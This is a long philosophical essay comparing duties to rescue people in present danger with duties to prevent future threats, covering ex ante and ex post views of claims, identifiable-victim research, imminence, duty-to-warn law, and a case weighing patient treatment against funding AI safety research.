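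Kelleher has two arguments against this reply. In the first, Alice has a 99 percent chance of dying and another person has a headache. We cure the headache, and Alice happens to survive. If her claim depended on what would actually happen to her, she had no claim to our help and we did not wrong her, which Kelleher thinks is clearly mistaken. In the second, each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the next hour, and the outcome is pure chance. On Brock and Wikler's view, nobody had a claim if nobody dies, one person had a very strong claim if one dies, and so on. It seems implausible that luck could determine afterward how many people had claims on us.

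Brock and Wikler could avoid much of this by following Otsuka and discounting a claim by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm. We would then have to help Alice, whatever happens later, because she will very probably die. It is harder to explain why failing to help her wronged her if she survives. They could borrow Suikkanen's idea that people can object to having faced a risk, but then Alice would have a much stronger objection than anyone in the million, which is close to what Daniels said.

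Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has a much stronger claim than anyone else, but denies that this settles whom we should help. He imagines that a retreating enemy has left behind two automated firing squads, and we can stop only one. The first has a gun pointed at a single prisoner. The second has 1,000 prisoners tied to numbered posts, and its gun will shoot whichever one a random number generator selects. Whichever squad we don't stop will kill exactly one person. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other, although the single prisoner faces certain death and each of the 1,000 faces only a one-in-a-thousand risk. He concludes that when the numbers of deaths are equal we may help either group, and that the case for prevention is stronger when it would save more lives.

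His earlier review, *Prevention vs. Treatment* (2012), contains a more symmetrical version with two firing squads. In one, 1,000 marksmen fire at one prisoner, but only one marksman has live bullets. In the other, one marksman with live bullets faces 1,000 prisoners. Kelleher initially shared Daniels's intuition about the tablets but didn't have the same reaction to the firing squads.

The case is awkward for both ex ante views. Frick would have to save the single prisoner. So would Steuwer, as long as the machine has not picked a number and nothing settles what it will pick. But if the machine has already picked one and nobody has looked, Steuwer would say that one of the 1,000 is already doomed and has as strong a claim as the single prisoner. It is hard to believe that our choice should depend on whether the machine has picked yet.

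Kelleher isn't sure how far to trust his intuition. A defender of rescue could reply that stopping either squad is a rescue, since the 1,000 prisoners are standing in front of a loaded gun. On that reply, a low risk to each person does not weaken a duty to rescue, but the case leaves open whether we have an equally strong duty to prevent more distant dangers. The case also stipulates that one of the 1,000 will die, whereas there is a 37 percent chance that nobody would drown in the unfenced pond. Someone might have a better reason to stop the first squad if each of the 1,000 prisoners faced a separate gun with a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing, because then perhaps none of them would die.

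Kelleher also relies on the fact that he, Daniels, and Brock and Wikler all favor prevention when it saves more lives, even though they disagree about claims. That agreement is weaker support now that Frick has defended rescuing Jones, the trapped miner, over safety work that would save more lives.

Another objection is that moving a health service's money from treatment to prevention is unfair to people who are already ill, because they lose their treatment and are too late to gain much from the prevention. Kelleher reports that the philosopher Paul Menzel accepts that this is unfair, but thinks saving more lives can outweigh the unfairness. Menzel adds that the unfairness lasts for only one generation, since people who fall ill later will have benefited from a lower risk. This is a good reason to plan a gradual change, but it doesn't help present patients. Menzel seems reluctant to conclude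 that we should never treat anyone when prevention would do more good.

### Rescue without the rule of rescue

Health policy experts often call the preference for identified patients the rule of rescue. Rulli and Millum distinguish a psychological tendency to favor such patients even at great cost from a moral principle that tells us to do so. They argue that the principle is indefensible because no plausible meaning of "identifiable" makes it morally important. If it means that the rescuer knows who the victim is, it excludes a drowning stranger, whom we must save. If it means only that we can single the victim out, it includes the children in Calcutta, so it doesn't limit the duty as the principle's supporters want. The remaining possibility is that the victim is salient, meaning that we see them as an individual and not as one of many. But a moving story or gruesome symptoms can make someone's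 need more salient without giving that person a better claim to treatment.

The argument is a persuasive objection to favoring people because we can identify them. It doesn't show that it is wrong to favor people for being at high risk, which is Frick's reason for rescuing Jones. Rulli and Millum themselves define rescue in terms of "near-certain" harm, so they would need a separate argument against giving extra weight to near-certainty.

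They accept that individuals have a duty to perform easy rescues, but think that bioethicists should pay more attention to the duties of institutions and professionals. A public health insurer has a duty to put the needs of the particular population it serves first. It also owes fairness to everyone in that population, so it must sometimes refuse one patient an expensive rescue to provide smaller benefits to many others. An individual rescuer who refuses to make a large sacrifice is protecting her own interests, whereas the insurer is protecting other people who also have a claim on its money.

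Institutions can also share the cost of rescue among many people, as taxpayers do when they fund a fire department. They could compensate the man who destroys his sports car to save a child from a train. They can also make rescue less necessary. Rulli and Millum describe malaria researchers in Mali who find that a participant in their study has a severe heart defect that no hospital in the country can treat. If flying her abroad for surgery would cost too much, the researchers can still press for better health care in Mali so that later patients can be treated there.

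Professionals have stronger duties because of their choice of role, their profession's history and its implicit contract with society. A lifeguard has a special duty to save swimmers, but no such duty to people in burning buildings. A heart surgeon may perform a transplant, at least up to some threshold, even though spending the same money on better sanitation would save more lives. Likewise, Coby Howard's doctor might have been right to argue for Coby's bone marrow transplant even if Oregon was right not to pay for it.

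This lets a doctor put the patient in front of her first without requiring a legislature to do the same. Firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before they answer a call, but someone has to decide how much to spend on fire engines and how much on smoke alarms. These professional duties also don't put rescue ahead of prevention in general. A mine inspector chose her job too, and if that makes her duties stricter, she may be as strictly bound to report a weak roof as a rescue worker is to dig out a miner after the roof falls.

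### Pummer on distance and frequent opportunities

In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), the philosopher Theron Pummer argues that we have powerful reasons to help distant strangers as well as nearby ones. He rejects consequentialism and distinguishes requiring reasons, which count toward making an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can stop an act from being obligatory without counting against it morally. For example, someone who would lose both legs by saving a stranger has a permitting reason not to do it, though saving the stranger would still be admirable.

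According to Pummer, our requiring reasons to help are no weaker when the victim is far away, when her need is less noticeable or when other people could help. It also makes little difference if we can't know whom we will save, provided that our help will probably save someone. Frequent opportunities to help don't weaken requiring reasons either, but they can strengthen our permitting reasons not to help, because the sacrifices add up over a lifetime. Pummer counts the strain of constantly looking out for people to help as one of these sacrifices. Someone who could save a life every week by writing a check may therefore sometimes refuse, even though someone who meets only one drowning child in her life must save him.

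Like Scanlon's allowance for earlier sacrifices, this protects a helper's freedom without a limit based on distance. Pummer also recognizes reasons of autonomy, which permit someone to become a doctor in a poor country even if she would be better off as a banker and could donate enough to save more lives.

But permission not to help doesn't always include permission to help less effectively. Suppose a woman can spend $6,000 either to save one child from a pond or to save two people through a malaria charity. If giving up the money is a large enough sacrifice, she may keep it. But if she spends it, Pummer thinks she must save the two and leave the child in the pond, because saving only the child would cost her just as much. A further consideration, such as a special connection to the child, could change this.

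Igneski, who holds that rescue is a perfect duty, disagrees and expects many others to disagree too. She thinks Pummer's explanations will appeal mainly to people who already share his intuitions, and that he doesn't explain how strong a permitting reason must be to defeat a requirement. Her account doesn't settle the case either, because she argues that rescue leaves less choice, not that it always comes first.

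Igneski also thinks Pummer too readily compares giving to charity with pulling someone out of a pond. She cites Larry Temkin, who argues that foreign aid can weaken local democratic institutions and may do more harm than good. This is an important objection to some charities, but it concerns the side effects of aid rather than the difference between rescue and prevention. A town can prevent drownings by fencing its own pond without weakening anyone's institutions, and foreign aid can pay for emergency rescues as well as vaccines.

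Muñoz, who reviewed *The Rules of Rescue*, finds the book's treatment of risk too brief. He considers two lotteries. One gives Alan a 99 percent chance of being saved. The other picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99 percent chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks we have more reason to choose the second lottery, because it will almost certainly save more lives. But before the draw, it gives each of the ten billion only about a one-in-five-billion chance of being saved. On an ex ante view with partial aggregation, claims that weak are not relevant to Alan's, so we should save him.

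Pummer is open to partial aggregation, so he needs an argument against the ex ante view, and Muñoz finds none in the book. Kelleher's firing squad example could provide one. Muñoz points out that without such an argument, people might have to favor charities that concentrate their help on a few identifiable people over charities that save more lives but give no particular person a large chance of being saved.

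### Conspicuous need and identified victims

If prevention matters as much as rescue, we need to explain why leaving a child in a pond seems so much worse than declining to pay for a fence. Peter Unger proposes an explanation in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). He describes a driver who refuses to take a badly injured stranger to the hospital because the blood would do $5,000 of damage to the seats of his vintage car. The stranger loses a leg. Unger compares the driver with someone who throws away a UNICEF appeal for $100, and as a result more than thirty children die. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the other person, although the donation would have cost far less and done far more good.

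Unger argues that we react this way mainly because the stranger's need is more conspicuous. Like Rulli and Millum, he doesn't think a need is more important to meet because it is conspicuous. He thinks our harsh judgment of the driver is the reliable one, and that we should judge the person who ignored the appeal just as harshly.

An experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) seemed to support the idea that individual victims especially move us. The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and a short description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, while people who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Other participants first read that people typically react more strongly to specific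 individuals than to statistics. Among them, those who then saw the girl gave only $1.36 on average, and those who read the facts gave $1.26.

Learning about the effect therefore made people more consistent by making them less generous. Small and colleagues concluded only that people had been inconsistent, not that they had given too much to the girl or too little to the others. This is awkward for Unger, because the participants became consistent by giving less to the girl, whereas he recommends giving more to the others.

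Later research suggests that the effect is much smaller than this experiment indicated, if it exists at all. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. That correlation accounts for about 0.25 percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for needing help. When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed these results to allow for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the estimate fell to 0.002.

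Maier and colleagues (2024) also repeated the original experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. FORRT's replication database lists this attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the 95 percent confidence interval extended only to 0.3 percent. Another team repeated an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov with 1,835 Americans, who read about either one sick child or eight who needed a $500,000 drug. Names, ages and pictures made no detectable difference to how much of an imaginary $5 participants would give, whether they read about one child or eight.

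Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports on a July 2026 survey of the field by René Bekkers and colleagues. They found the effect had failed to appear in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. However, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which covers 21 systematic reviews and 1,339 studies, lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise money. But Bekkers and colleagues warn that combining only published studies tends to exaggerate effects, so the failed replications are probably better evidence.

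The failure of the effect doesn't mean that donors give wherever they can save the most lives. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found a correlation of 0.42 between how effective people considered a charity and how much they gave. In experiments that varied how effective the charity appeared, the correlation was only 0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.17).

None of these findings directly compares rescue with prevention. In the experiment by Small and colleagues, the statistics described anonymous people who were already going hungry, not people who might be in danger later. All the participants were also told that their money would go toward the same food crisis, so the picture of the girl didn't change what a donation would do. Small and Loewenstein's experiments, which compared recipients already picked with recipients yet to be picked, came a little closer. But in one of them, which asked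 for donations to build a house for a needy family, every family the charity might select already needed a house.

The failed replications make it harder to dismiss the intuition about the pond as a response to a name and a face. Perhaps people are responding to the near-certainty that the child will die or to the absence of other helpers, and many deontologists think those features matter morally. But the replications don't refute Unger, because a man bleeding at the side of the road is far more conspicuous than a photograph in a fundraising letter.

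Even a large and reliable effect would not settle the moral question. Parents notice danger to their own children sooner than danger to other people's, but that doesn't show they have no special duty to their own. Explaining what causes an intuition discredits it only if we also have reason to think the cause is morally irrelevant. Rulli and Millum give a reason for thinking this about salience, and it would be just as good if people donated the same amount to everyone.

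## Whether imminence matters in itself

To test whether imminence matters in itself, we need two cases that differ only in how soon the harm will occur.

### One lever, two delays

Suppose a walker comes to a greasy lever that will lock permanently in one minute. Pulling it will ruin her $1,000 suit. In the first case, a notice beside the lever names and pictures a fourteen-year-old girl who has a 99 percent chance of drowning in one minute unless the walker pulls it. In the second, the notice shows a four-year-old girl who has the same chance of drowning in ten years unless the walker pulls the lever now. Each girl is fifty miles away, and pulling the lever would remove the danger entirely. Nobody else can reach the lever in time, and nobody will be able to warn or save either girl later.

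The girls' ages matter because each would die at fourteen without help, so they have equally much to lose by drowning. If both were four today, the second would live ten years longer than the first even without help, so she would have less to lose.

The two cases differ very little except in date. The first girl may be terrified now, but the second will be just as terrified in ten years. The walker could use the delay to do the second girl some other good, such as paying for music lessons, but no one would accept a decade of music lessons in place of the rest of her life. The walker also can't appeal to Pummer's view about the timing of sacrifices. He says in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023) that people may make their sacrifices for others early, save them for later or spread them out, as long as they can reasonably expect to do enough over a lifetime. That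 view concerns when the helper makes the sacrifice, and the walker would make it today in both cases.

Suppose the second girl is drowning now, and we learn that ten years ago a man knew this would almost certainly happen and let it happen to save his suit. It's hard to believe he did less wrong than a man who refused to help her a minute ago.

Some people will still feel that the first lever is more urgent, and would choose it if they could pull only one. But in real life a lot can change in ten years, and we may keep assuming this even when told to assume the opposite. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments don't settle the matter, because they didn't vary the delay before the harm. An experiment on delay would have to tell participants that the chance of success is the same in both cases, and then check that they believed it.

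### Counting later deaths for less

Imminence would matter in itself if a death counted for less simply because it came later. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that economists commonly discount future income, but that most philosophers reject discounting well-being just because it lies in the future. Joseph Heath is among those who accept it. The usual reasons for discounting money don't carry over easily to lives. A dollar today can earn interest and be worth more in ten years, but the four-year-old's life can't be invested that way.

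Discounting also doesn't explain well why rescue should be a strict duty and prevention optional. At 3 percent a year, a death in ten years would count for about 74 percent as much as a death today. If the required sacrifice fell in proportion, someone who had to give up $1,000 for the first girl would still have to give up $744 for the second. A much higher rate could make the second lever optional, but it would have absurd results over longer periods. If a death in ten years counted for a tenth as much as a death today, a death in a hundred years would count for one ten-billionth as much, and letting one person die today would be worse than letting everyone on Earth die a century from now.

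There are better reasons to give less weight to the distant future, but they don't apply to the lever case. The economist Tyler Cowen would discount the well-being of people thousands of years away because humanity may be extinct by then. This discount is for uncertainty, so it favors neither girl, since both are equally likely to drown. Schmidt and Barrett also mention arguments from agent-relative reasons, like a parent's reason to favor her own child. Perhaps our ties to later generations are weaker than our ties to our own generation, but both girls are alive now and are strangers to the walker.

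Schmidt and Barrett describe a case like the levers, in which pressing a button would either end injustices in a distant country at once or prevent them in the far future. They think we ought to press it whether or not we have duties to the people there in particular. Deontologists such as Miller, who hold that a rescuer owes her help to a particular person, may find this less persuasive when the victims aren't born yet. Our choices can affect who is born, so it may be unclear whom we would wrong by doing nothing. This problem doesn't arise with the four-year-old, because she already exists and the walker knows her name.

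### What usually comes with imminence

If the delay makes no difference by itself, our sense that it does may come from other features of imminent threats. The table gives examples of imminent threats that lack these features and distant threats that have them.

| Feature | An imminent threat without it | A distant threat with it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain harm | A child is playing on ice that may hold | A child has a gene that almost always kills by the age of thirty |
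| Last chance to help | A man is drifting toward a bridge where a second rescuer is waiting | A visitor can fasten a loose grille only before engineers flood a reservoir |
| No time for others to step in | A bather is struggling in front of three lifeguards | A dying engineer is the only person who knows that a dam is cracked |
| Victim unable to protect herself | A woman on a railroad track would step off if someone shouted | A newborn needs an injection this week to prevent a fatal illness at twenty |
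| Known victim | A gunman is about to fire into a crowd | A patient has told his doctor whom he plans to kill next year |

Certainty can justify a stricter duty. Suppose that in each of the next ten years there is a 10 percent chance that something will remove the danger to the second girl, such as her family moving away or the town draining the pond. Her chance of drowning without help then falls to about 35 percent, and on the ex ante view her claim is only about a third as strong as the first girl's. Most distant threats are uncertain like this, so a rule that puts imminent threats first will often give the right answer. But it will give the wrong answer if the ice will probably hold, because the child with the fatal gene then has a stronger claim than the child on the ice.

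The last chance to help matters for a different reason. If the second lever will work for another ten years, the walker can come back tomorrow in overalls and keep her suit. Waiting can also show whether the girl still needs help. The walker may therefore choose when to pull the lever, but that doesn't entitle her never to pull it. She also has to consider the risk that the lever will jam while she waits. If that risk is 2 percent each year, it adds up to about 17 percent over nine years. As with the slow poison, the deadline for helping can come long before the harm.

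A long delay also gives other people time to help, which can be a good reason not to expect one particular walker to act. If hundreds of people will pass the lever, they could share the cost of a new suit, or the town could send someone in work clothes. But as with the idle crowd at Singer's pond, this excuses the walker only if somebody else is likely to act.

The girl might also be able to save herself. A four-year-old has ten years to learn to swim, and a teenager who knows about a danger can often avoid it. If a warning would be enough, the walker can telephone the girl's parents without ruining her own suit. This makes the required help easier to give, but the walker still has to make the call. The victim's own choices matter more when she already knows about the danger and can easily avoid it, as with Kelleher's motorists who won't wear seatbelts. They matter much less when she is an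 infant or when nobody has told her.

Knowing who the victim is does the least to justify a stricter duty. If the notice had no name or photograph, but it were still certain that one particular four-year-old girl would drown without help, the walker would still know exactly what to do, so she would have what Igneski calls determinacy. Frick and Steuwer would disagree about whether the girl's claim would then be weaker, but neither would make the answer depend on whether she would drown in ten years or in one minute.

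### A separate morality for emergencies

A defender of imminence can reply that emergencies need special rules even if each one only combines features that also occur elsewhere. The legal scholar Weinrib (1980) develops this position in most detail in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*. In common-law countries such as Canada and the United States, a person who refuses to toss a rope to a drowning stranger has generally broken no legal duty, because the stranger would have been in danger even if that person had not been there. Weinrib argues that courts should require rescue in an emergency when the rescuer can help without significant inconvenience.

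Weinrib's Kantian argument starts from the fact that people need life and health to pursue any aim. Someone who claims the freedom to pursue her own aims must therefore recognize that others have a claim to life and health too. Disease, hunger and poverty also threaten life and health, so the moral duty extends beyond emergencies. But the duty doesn't settle who should help whom. A judge who ordered one rich person to support one poor person would be unfair to that rich person and to all the other poor people, so Weinrib would leave this kind of help to welfare programs. In an emergency, however, there is usually one obvious victim and one obvious rescuer, and "an imminent peril cannot await assistance from the appropriate social institutions."

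Weinrib also offers a utilitarian argument based on reliance. If people could count on others to meet their ordinary needs, they might work less or take less care. But few people would deliberately put themselves in danger of drowning because a stranger is obliged to rescue them. He therefore thinks we can require help in emergencies without the harmful effects of requiring it in general.

Weinrib also draws on contract law. Courts usually let people charge what they like, but few people think a court should enforce a bargain that a ship's crew forced on marooned whalers in return for rescuing them. Since courts already refuse to let rescuers exploit an emergency, he argues, requiring them to help would take away little legitimate freedom. He contrasts this with a 1971 case in which a court ordered homeless families out of empty houses they had moved into in the London borough of Southwark.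 People ordinarily buy and rent housing, and the families' need came from poverty, not from an unusual event.

All three arguments apply to the second lever. There is one victim and one possible rescuer, and no welfare program can help once the lever locks. Nobody will become careless in the hope that a stranger will pull a lever for them ten years in advance. And if the walker demanded the parents' house as her price, the bargain would be as exploitative as the one with the whalers. The arguments don't apply to the ordinary pond fence, which a town can buy at the usual price and pay for out of taxes. So Weinrib gives good reasons to treat the drowning child and the fence differently, but those reasons depend on how exceptional the case is and who else can help, not on how soon someone will die.

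Weinrib thinks the moral duty to rescue is broader than the legal duty he proposes, and he denies that it is limited to emergencies. He considers a surgeon in Calcutta who is the only person able to perform an operation in Meerut, a long journey away. His proposed law would not require the surgeon to go, because the journey is a serious inconvenience, but he thinks the surgeon might well have a moral duty to go.

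Tom Sorell's *Emergencies and Politics* (2013) is about situations in which people must act fast to prevent serious harm, and in which governments may be justified in doing things that would ordinarily be wrong. The need to act fast is a good reason to have simple, strict rules, since a rescuer who stops to calculate her fair share may arrive too late. But the walker at the second lever also has only a minute to decide, so she needs a simple rule as much as anyone at a pond.

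Jennifer Rubenstein's *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015) examines how people win attention and money by calling something an emergency. It is easier to make that claim about a sudden flood than about a disease that has killed people every year for decades. If imminence doesn't matter in itself, the flood should come first only when waiting would lead to more deaths there. Garrett, in *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, makes a related complaint about medicine. He argues that the idea of rescue gets much of its appeal from treating patients' needs as random, unforeseen events between two people. A hospital can predict roughly how many people will have heart attacks this year, even though it can't predict who they will be or when, so it can't reasonably call all of these cases unforeseen.

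### Duties to prepare

Chiara Cordelli applies a similar thought to individuals in *Prospective Duties and the Demands of Beneficence* (2018), arguing that people have duties to prepare before anyone needs their help. Without such duties, a person who lives beside a dangerous river could avoid ever having to rescue anyone by never learning to swim or keeping a rope. Each time someone fell in, she could truthfully say that saving him would be too dangerous for her. It seems wrong that she could escape a strict duty so easily.

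A duty to prepare is awkward for anyone who thinks that rescue is required and prevention is optional. Someone who buys a rope when nobody is in danger doesn't know whom she will save, if anyone. Suppose the rope costs $50 and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will ever save a life with it. That comes to an average of $50,000 per life saved, whereas the pond fence saves a life for $1,000. If she has to buy the rope, we need to explain why she doesn't have to contribute to the fence.

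One explanation is that the rope prepares her for a duty that would fall on her alone, while the fence is a job for the whole town. But this again appeals to the absence of other helpers, and it fails when the fence is on her own land and nobody else may build there. Another is cost, since $50 is a small sacrifice and $1,000 isn't. But twenty neighbors could pay for the fence with $50 each, and anyone who refused to contribute would need some other excuse.

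### The danger that the law requires

It is hard to find support for either side in the common law, which traditionally requires little help of any kind. In 1898 the Supreme Court of New Hampshire imagined a man beside a railroad who could, in complete safety, save a two-year-old on the track from an approaching train. The court thought he was morally required to save the child but would owe no damages if he didn't.

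Laws that require strangers to help mostly address present danger. Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders’ Duty to Warn*, counts 29 American states that require bystanders to assist a person in danger or alert the police. Only Vermont and Rhode Island require anyone to intervene physically. German law goes further and allows up to a year in prison for anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency when they could do so without significant risk.

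A duty to warn, by contrast, can arise before a threat is imminent. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a vacation in Brazil. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar but soon let him go. No one warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and after she came home he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include warning her. The threat was not imminent in the way a drowning is, since Tarasoff was thousands of miles away when Poddar made it.

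Many states have since adopted some version of this duty, and courts have applied it to slower dangers. When a California hospital didn't tell a patient that surgery had exposed her to HIV, a court allowed a claim by someone who was harmed as a result, even though the hospital couldn't have known who that person would be. In Pennsylvania, a doctor who gives a patient bad advice about hepatitis B can be liable to anyone who then catches it through physical intimacy with the patient.

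Bachar reviews these cases and identifies four factors, not including imminence, that seem to guide courts, often without their saying so. They are the defendant's expertise in recognizing the risk, how certain the danger is, how small the burden of giving a warning is compared with the harm, and whether the defendant is especially well placed to give one.

Courts have cared more about whether there is a known victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn when a dangerous person had threatened to kill a young child, but no child in particular. The court doubted that repeated warnings to the general public would make anyone safer, which is no reason to value unknown children less. Courts in Connecticut and Delaware, however, have extended the duty to groups of potential victims, and in Wisconsin it can cover people whom nobody could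 have foreseen.

These cases don't show that a stranger has the same duty toward a distant victim as toward a drowning one, because therapists have a special relationship with their patients. Courts have generally refused to extend the duty to clergy, universities or schools. But the therapist's relationship with the patient, much like an emergency in Weinrib's account, picks out one person from everybody who might have helped, so a court has less need for the danger to be immediate.

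Bachar would extend the duty to former employers who have good evidence that someone they dismissed is a serial abuser, requiring them to warn others even though they don't know who the next victim will be. New Jersey and some other states already have laws of this kind to stop schools from passing abusive teachers on to other schools. For colleagues with the same evidence, Bachar favors a moral duty but not a legal one, since a legal duty would expose too many people to lawsuits. Weinrib might now resist even a legal duty limited to employers, because in later work, as Bachar notes, he argued that private law forbids us to injure others but doesn't require us to benefit them.

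Bachar acknowledges that a warning differs importantly from a rescue because a drowning stranger is plainly in danger, whereas we may never know whether a predicted attack would have happened. A warning can also ruin the reputation of the person it names. Psychiatrists' predictions of violence are only modestly better than chance, so some of the people they warn about would never have hurt anyone. The risk of wronging an innocent person is a good reason to require strong evidence before acting against someone who has not yet done the harm. But that risk is just as great when the attack is predicted for tonight as when it is predicted for later, so it does not show that imminence matters in itself.

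## Treating patients now or funding AI safety research

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, asks whether we should save a few people who are already dying or protect a whole country from a danger that would kill everyone at once but will probably never materialize. In the paper's example, Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a procedure for ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the procedure and will almost certainly survive with it. The 100 million people in a country face a one-in-a-million risk that AI will cause a fatal catastrophe in their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation to research would halve this risk to five in ten million.

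The research would lower the risk of death for each of 100 million people by one in two million, saving 50 lives on average, 40 more than the procedure would. But the procedure would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. If we measure claims by the change in risk, a patient's claim is about two million times as strong as that of anyone the research would protect. Curran argues that deontologists who object to adding up small claims should tell Arthur to treat the patients.

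Curran's wider target is longtermism, the view that we should prioritize improving the lives of people in the very far future. Longtermists often favor work on AI safety because so many people may live later if humanity survives. Curran grants that such work may do far more good on average. She chose the numbers in Arthur's case for illustration, not as an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

### Four ways to compare the claims

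On the ex ante view without aggregation, each patient's claim beats each citizen's, however many citizens there are, so Arthur should treat the patients.

With partial aggregation, funding the research could still take priority if the citizens' claims are relevant to the patients'. Curran tests for relevance with an idea from Alex Voorhoeve. A harm can be relevant to a greater harm only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer it to save someone else from the greater one. You may refuse to lose your legs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache. Curran then imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will hit and kill him. Most people think he must cross anyway. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death, like a headache, is not relevant to the loss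 of a life, so we may not add up the citizens' claims against the patients'.

The ex post view looks more promising for funding the research, and would support it if the citizens' risks were independent. About 100 of them would then die without Arthur's donation and about 50 with it. He could be practically certain of saving more than ten people, each with a claim about as strong as a patient's. Even contractualists who never add claims together can favor the larger group when the individual claims are equal. Scanlon argues that if we can save either one person or two, the second person in the pair could complain if we decided as though she weren't there.

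But an AI catastrophe of the kind Curran describes would kill everyone in the country or no one. Arthur has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people, and otherwise he saves nobody. There is no outcome in which he saves 50. So on the ex post view there are 100 million possible victims, and we have to discount each one's claim against death by 99.99995 percent. Their claims are then as weak as they were on the ex ante view, so the ex post view also favors treating the patients.

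Someone who is willing to add claims together doesn't face this problem. Curran (2022) points out, in an earlier version of the argument in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, that we could add up all 100 million deaths and discount the total, for a combined claim worth about 50 deaths. The shared catastrophe would then count for as much as the independent deaths. It counts for less only if each claim has to be strong enough by itself before we add it to the others.

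Steuwer's example of the gas that might kill all Californians together has a similar result, which he treated as an objection to the ex post view. Curran thinks the difference between independent and shared risks matters morally. She thinks averages matter only as a guide to what we can expect to happen, and so to what we can say to the people we don't help. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would have died if he had saved them. With a shared risk, he would have to admit that almost certainly nobody else would have died. Curran thinks it would be disrespectful to let the patients die on that basis, so she reaches the same verdict for the ex post view with partial aggregation.

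This account explains well why the patients might feel aggrieved, but it is harder to accept from the citizens' point of view. A woman with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by AI has just as much reason to want protection whether she would die alone or with her neighbors.

### Larger risks, flight paths and volcanoes

Curran argues that the strength of people's claims depends on how much a donation lowers their risk, not on how high the risk was beforehand. This is her reply to the objection that the real risk from AI may be far higher than one in a million. If the citizens faced a 20 percent risk and Arthur could lower it by only one in two million, their claims would be no stronger than before. She allows, however, that people in great danger are already badly off and might have some extra priority for that reason.

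Another objection is that we could judge whether the citizens' claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability. Since the citizens and the patients would all lose their lives, the citizens' claims would be relevant, and after discounting they would add up to 50 deaths against ten. Curran answers with the example of an airline route that would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the only inhabitant of an island below to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If we judged relevance before discounting, his possible death would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, and no plane could take the route. This is a strong objection to judging relevance first, though there are other ways to let small risks of death count.

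The most damaging objection is that the argument seems to imply that ordinary disaster prevention is wrong. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, describes a city of ten million people below a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money would save Donald, who is dying in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would expect a government to choose it. Yet Donald's claim is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's, and the residents would all die together, so a contractualist should save Donald on both the ex ante and the ex post view.

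Curran admits that this is hard to accept and suggests two ways supporters of the ex post view could avoid it. One is to judge a whole program of disaster prevention rather than each project. A country that protects itself against enough floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save some lives, even if it can't expect any one project to do so. The other is to look at why a project will probably save nobody. A good evacuation plan will work if the volcano erupts, and an eruption becomes more likely the longer we wait. By contrast, we have little idea whether anything we do now will help people thousands of years from now, and waiting longer doesn't make success more likely.

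AI safety research could fall on either side of that distinction. A method that reliably stops a dangerous system resembles an evacuation plan, even if such a system is unlikely to appear. Research that may never produce a usable method is closer to trying to influence the distant future. The danger to Arthur's citizens would also come within their lifetimes, so the difficulty of predicting events thousands of years ahead doesn't explain why his donation would achieve so little for each of them.

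Curran leaves readers free to reject her conclusion about Arthur. She says some will take the argument as a reason to give up longtermism, and others as a reason to start adding claims together. She also raises the possibility that no consistent moral theory can both forbid letting a man die to spare a trainload of passengers a delay and permit work against catastrophic risks.

### Bednets and the two missiles

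*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a report from Rethink Priorities, applies similar reasoning to charitable giving. Rethink Priorities is an organization that researches how to do the most good. The report, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, argues that ex ante contractualists should usually favor charities like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, over work on preventing human extinction.

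"Rescue from Present Peril and Prevention of Future Threats in Deontological Ethics" gives the example of Amy, who has a 50 percent chance of dying in the next hour, while 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average and helping Amy saves half a life, but the report concludes that Amy's claim probably comes first. Likewise, a bednet makes a much larger difference to one person's chance of survival than a donation to prevent extinction usually does.

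But bednets are a surprising choice, because they also protect people from fairly small risks. A commenter on the report imagines Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless someone spends about $1 billion to cure her. The same money would buy over 300 million bednets at about $3 each. Even if a net lowers an especially vulnerable person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, Mary's claim is more than 300 times as strong as that person's. A contractualist who compares claims one at a time should therefore cure Mary, even though the nets might save tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

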